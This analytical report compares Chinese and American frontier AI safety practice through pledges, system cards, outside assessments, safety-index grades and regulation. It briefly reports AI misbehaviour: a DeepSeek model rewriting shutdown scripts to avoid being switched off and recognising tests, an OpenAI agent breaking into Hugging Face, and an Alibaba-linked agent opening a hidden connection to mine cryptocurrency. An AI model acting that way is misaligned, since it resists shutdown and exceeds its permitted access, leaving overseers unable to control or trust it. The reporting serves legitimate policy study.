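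The commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance, which DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai signed in December 2024, require less than the Seoul pledges. Signatories promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and be more open about what their models can do. They did not promise to define a level of risk at which they would stop, so a company could keep all these promises and still release a model it knew to be dangerous.

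### Testing and publishing results

Estimates of how often Chinese developers publish safety results depend heavily on whether one counts models or developers. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked at 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Concordia AI found that five of ten leading developers had reported results alongside at least one model in the past year.

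Both counts can be right, because Concordia AI counted companies and SemiAnalysis counted models. If a company releases 40 models and publishes results for one, Concordia AI counts it as publishing results, while SemiAnalysis counts 39 models without them. Many of the 857 models were probably small or slightly altered versions of others, which American companies don't always test separately either, and SemiAnalysis's count starts two years before such tests were common anywhere. Nobody seems to have counted American models the same way, so the 3.6 percent figure shows that Chinese disclosure is low but not how far it is behind American disclosure.

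SemiAnalysis stopped counting just before several Chinese companies became more open. On November 4, Tencent (2026) promised to publish the weights of its new model, Hy4, along with system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that the 81-page card included outside evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese company. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, came from OpenAI, which has published such cards since 2023. He may have brought the idea with him, but anyone at Tencent could also have read OpenAI's cards.

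DeepSeek went further in one respect by paying an outside group, Concordia AI, to test its model for a fee agreed in advance, with no right to change or veto the findings. The resulting *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. Without added guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of relevant cases to avoid being switched off. Concordia AI warns that the model often recognised this kind of test as a test, so the figure may not predict its behaviour in ordinary use.

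The assessment appeared on November 26, but the model's name suggests that the model dates from August 13. If so, DeepSeek released it before the findings were published. Concordia AI tested the model only by sending it requests, so it could not check what DeepSeek's staff had tested or how they decided to release the model.

This was still a large change from January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model without safety results. It published some that September in a paper in *Nature*, after referees had asked for more detail. The referees had leverage because DeepSeek wanted to publish in a famous journal. No American investor in a Chinese developer is known to have used its position to get more safety information.

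### Removing an ability or restricting it

Chinese and American companies now differ in how they limit their models' hacking ability. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that Tencent restricted the cybersecurity data it used to train Hy4. Thorbecke writes that Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly leave the ability in their strongest models, but filter requests and let only approved customers use it fully.

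The main cause of this apparent divergence is probably that Chinese companies release their weights, so they can't rely on filters and customer checks and have to weaken the model itself. OpenAI did something similar when it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, removing dangerous biological material from the training data. A Chinese company that keeps its best model closed can use filters and customer checks, as American companies do. Alibaba now keeps its most powerful model closed, according to Thorbecke.

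### What outsiders can check

A company can test its models without publishing anything, or ignore the policy it has published. Outsiders can't tell, for example, whether any test result would have made Z.ai cancel the release of GLM-5.3. American frameworks have a similar weakness. The Future of Life Institute says they sometimes lack measurable limits, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

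China and California both require companies to report some incidents to officials. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give companies only hours to report serious cases. California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026. Foreign developers can't learn from these reports if only officials see them.

Disclosing a safety incident can put pressure on a company as well as inform the public. After OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its agent had broken into Hugging Face, two members of Congress proposed a law requiring companies to be able to shut their models down. According to Last Week in AI (2026), 15 state attorneys general also told OpenAI to preserve its records, and OpenAI later disclosed a two-week pause in one type of training. Chinese companies seem to publish accounts of such incidents less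 often. But at the end of 2025, researchers linked to Alibaba reported in a technical paper that an agent they were training had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used their chips to mine cryptocurrency.

American developers sometimes criticise each other for dropping a safety practice, which suggests that they treat the practice as a norm. When Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 without safety results in July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly, and xAI published a model card the next month. No Chinese developer seems to have criticised another in this way. The clearest criticism across the border is Anthropic's test of the safeguards on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose developer competes with Anthropic. American and Chinese practices have become more similar, but there is little sign that developers in either country expect those in the other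 to follow them.

### Has the gap in grades narrowed?

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has a panel of experts grade AI developers from F (0 points) to A (4 points). Seven companies appear in both the July 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* and the edition published a year later.

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
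| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Without xAI, the gap between the average American and the average Chinese score was 1.4 points in both years. With xAI, whose score almost halved, the gap fell from about 1.3 points to 1.1. The institute has also changed some of its questions and reviewers, so small changes in the scores mean little. Chinese companies probably improved at about the same pace as most American ones and remained well behind. The 2026 grades came too early to include GLM-5.3's delayed release, Tencent's system card or DeepSeek's outside assessment.

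### The 60 percent rise in safety papers

The number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety published each month rose from around 36 in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). This increase of about 58 percent is consistent with the rise of roughly 60 percent that Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*. Both figures come from Concordia AI's annual report of July 2026.

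It compares only two single months, however, and monthly counts jump around. If researchers publish their papers independently of each other, the usual 95 percent range for the logarithm of the growth ratio is

ln(57/36) ± 1.96 × √(1/57 + 1/36) = 0.46 ± 0.42

Converted back, this is a rise of somewhere between about 4 and 140 percent. Chinese output almost certainly grew, but 60 percent is a rough estimate.

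*The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), an earlier Concordia AI report, found nearly 15 such papers a month in the six months before May 2024. Output therefore grew by about 5 or 6 percent a month until June 2025 and by a little under 5 percent a month after that. If Concordia AI counted the same way each time, the restrictions of 2025 had no obvious effect on the trend.

Publishing more safety papers does not necessarily make companies safer. Of the 28 main research groups that Concordia AI identified, 20 are at universities. Nick Corvino wrote in ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money", according to EconoTimes. China may be training many people who could run a developer's safety tests, but they can do so only if developers hire them. One encouraging sign is ByteDance's new safety department, which Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*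 noted in October 2026.

### The American retreat

Changes in American policy can also weaken a shared norm. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The next month Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States did not sign the summit's joint statement, which China had signed.

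Siddiqui and colleagues relied heavily on Biden's order when they compared American and Chinese documents. Some of the overlap they found in 2024 has disappeared because Washington withdrew that order, for reasons unrelated to investment in China.

Federal policy has since moved part of the way back, mostly in the name of national security. In June 2026, according to GCSP, Trump told agencies to design a voluntary scheme that would give the government access to the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Future of Life Institute reports that the Commerce Department also ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its launch that month. These steps show that the government still worries about dangerous models. But another country would find it harder to copy a sudden order under export-control law than a published rule about testing.

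The two governments can also weaken a norm by agreeing with each other. In September 2026 several American AI leaders called for slower development. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" and that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea of a slowdown as "fearmongering".

American companies have also retreated from safety commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Distrust of China could do harm here, because an American company that will pause only if Chinese companies do needs to know what those companies are doing. However, these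 companies' closest competitors are other American companies, so they might have weakened their commitments even if China had no AI industry.

### What Chinese regulation explains

Chinese law requires a great deal of testing, but mostly for risks other than catastrophic misuse. Since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has generally had to pass a security assessment. Under a technical standard from February 2024, the company should prepare at least 2,000 test questions, have people check the answers to at least 1,000 of them, and reach a pass rate of 90 percent. The questions cover subjects such as political content, discrimination and privacy, so a model could pass and still help someone make a virus more dangerous.

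In an interview summarised by the newsletter ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor who studies AI governance, said that China's rules on frontier AI do not require regular attacks on a model to find its weaknesses. She said the rules depend mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government". A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, according to AI Safety in China. Regulation therefore explains why Chinese developers test for political content and report some incidents, but it does not directly explain their new tests of hacking, biology and loss of control.

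It may explain them indirectly, because Chinese officials have been paying more attention to these dangers. The government's AI safety framework of September 2025 discussed weapons and AI that copies itself beyond human control, according to *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs. Thorbecke writes that a new version in September 2026 explicitly added loss of control, though the 2025 version had evidently covered at least part of it. She also reports that officials are planning a law covering AI's full life cycle. A company that expects such a law has a reason to start testing before the law requires it.

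One large state-backed testing institution extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks in 2026, according to AI Safety in China. But the state-led benchmark described in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) addresses concerns such as data leaks and false answers. If Chinese developers come to rely on domestic benchmarks, they may test as much as American companies but for different risks.

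### Public documents and foreign markets

Much of the similarity probably comes from people in one country reading what people in the other have published. Biden's order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and California later used the same number. GCSP reports that a Chinese framework has a separate tier for advanced systems near that level. Independent teams would be unlikely to choose almost the same number, since nothing in particular happens to a model at 10²⁶ operations. Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek also used Anthropic's Agentic-Misalignment test and the Shutdown-Resistance test from the American group Palisade Research, both of which are described publicly online.

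Foreign markets may also matter. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", including foreign developers that offer them in Europe. The code of practice that explains these duties names four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. The DeepSeek assessment has "systemic risk" in its title and covers the same risks except nuclear and radiological weapons. Concordia AI also took part in a European workshop in 2026 on what outside evaluators should have to prove about themselves. DeepSeek may have had other reasons for the assessment, but its contents match the European rules more closely than anything in Chinese law.

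If access to European customers prompted this assessment, then a commercial tie spread a safety practice, although the tie was to Europe and didn't involve ownership. Similar pressure from American customers might soon grow or disappear. Maxwell reports that the Trump administration is considering disclosure requirements for American companies that use Chinese models. Some of those companies might then ask their Chinese suppliers for test results. Others might switch to American models, which would leave the Chinese suppliers with fewer American customers to satisfy.

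Foreign criticism has changed Chinese scientific practice before. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui caused an international outcry by announcing that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. According to *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, China then outlawed unauthorised editing of genes that people pass on to their children, set up a national ethics committee and brought many of its rules into line with European and North American ones, at least on paper. China did this without any foreign shareholder demanding it. But the scandal was very public, and few Chinese companies stood to lose money from the ban, whereas a strict rule on releasing AI models would cost some of China's most valuable companies a lot of money.

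Chinese developers might also have started testing simply because their models became dangerous enough to need it. Z.ai's delay is consistent with this, since it came four months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for the same reason. But this explanation doesn't account for why the three Chinese companies in the index still had no frameworks almost three years after Anthropic's first, when Chinese models are only months behind American ones.

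### Why the dates cannot settle the cause

In January 2025, the outbound investment rule took effect, the Commerce Department put Z.ai on its Entity List, Trump revoked Biden's order, and DeepSeek became world-famous with R1. Any change in Chinese safety practice later that year could be a response to one or more of these events, or to none. DeepSeek, for example, may have published R1's safety results because its new fame brought journalists and scientific referees who asked about them.

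There are also too few developers for a useful statistical comparison. Americans can buy shares in Alibaba and Z.ai, but DeepSeek has no known American shareholder, and it has the lowest grade of the three in the 2026 index. This is weak evidence that American ownership helps, because DeepSeek would have a one in three chance of coming last even if ownership made no difference.

Any harm from lost contact may also not be visible yet. If Yao Shunyu did help produce Tencent's new system card, the card reflects contact from before the latest restrictions, and people like him could keep improving Chinese practice for some time even if fewer young researchers get the same experience.

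Even if Chinese safety practice has clearly improved, the cuts may have done harm, because it might have improved faster without them. If five of the ten leading developers report safety results but seven would have done so had the ties remained, the cuts did damage. If only four would have, the cuts helped. Nobody can observe how many developers would have reported results with the ties in place.

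Companies in other countries give a rough idea of how American ownership affects safety practice when no government forces it to end. In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, which had already given up its Chinese holdings. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and the deal came with an agreement on security and responsible AI that the American and Emirati governments supported. G42 published a frontier safety framework within a year. It had also signed the Seoul pledges and wanted American chips, so Microsoft's investment may not be the reason. Still, this is the best available example of an American owner that knew about safety, had the power to ask for safety commitments and put them in writing.

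The French developer Mistral's record is evidence to the contrary. Its American shareholders include Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Microsoft, and it signed the Seoul pledges too. But in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave it 0.33 points, the lowest score of the nine companies in the index, including the Chinese ones, and was still urging it to publish a full safety framework.
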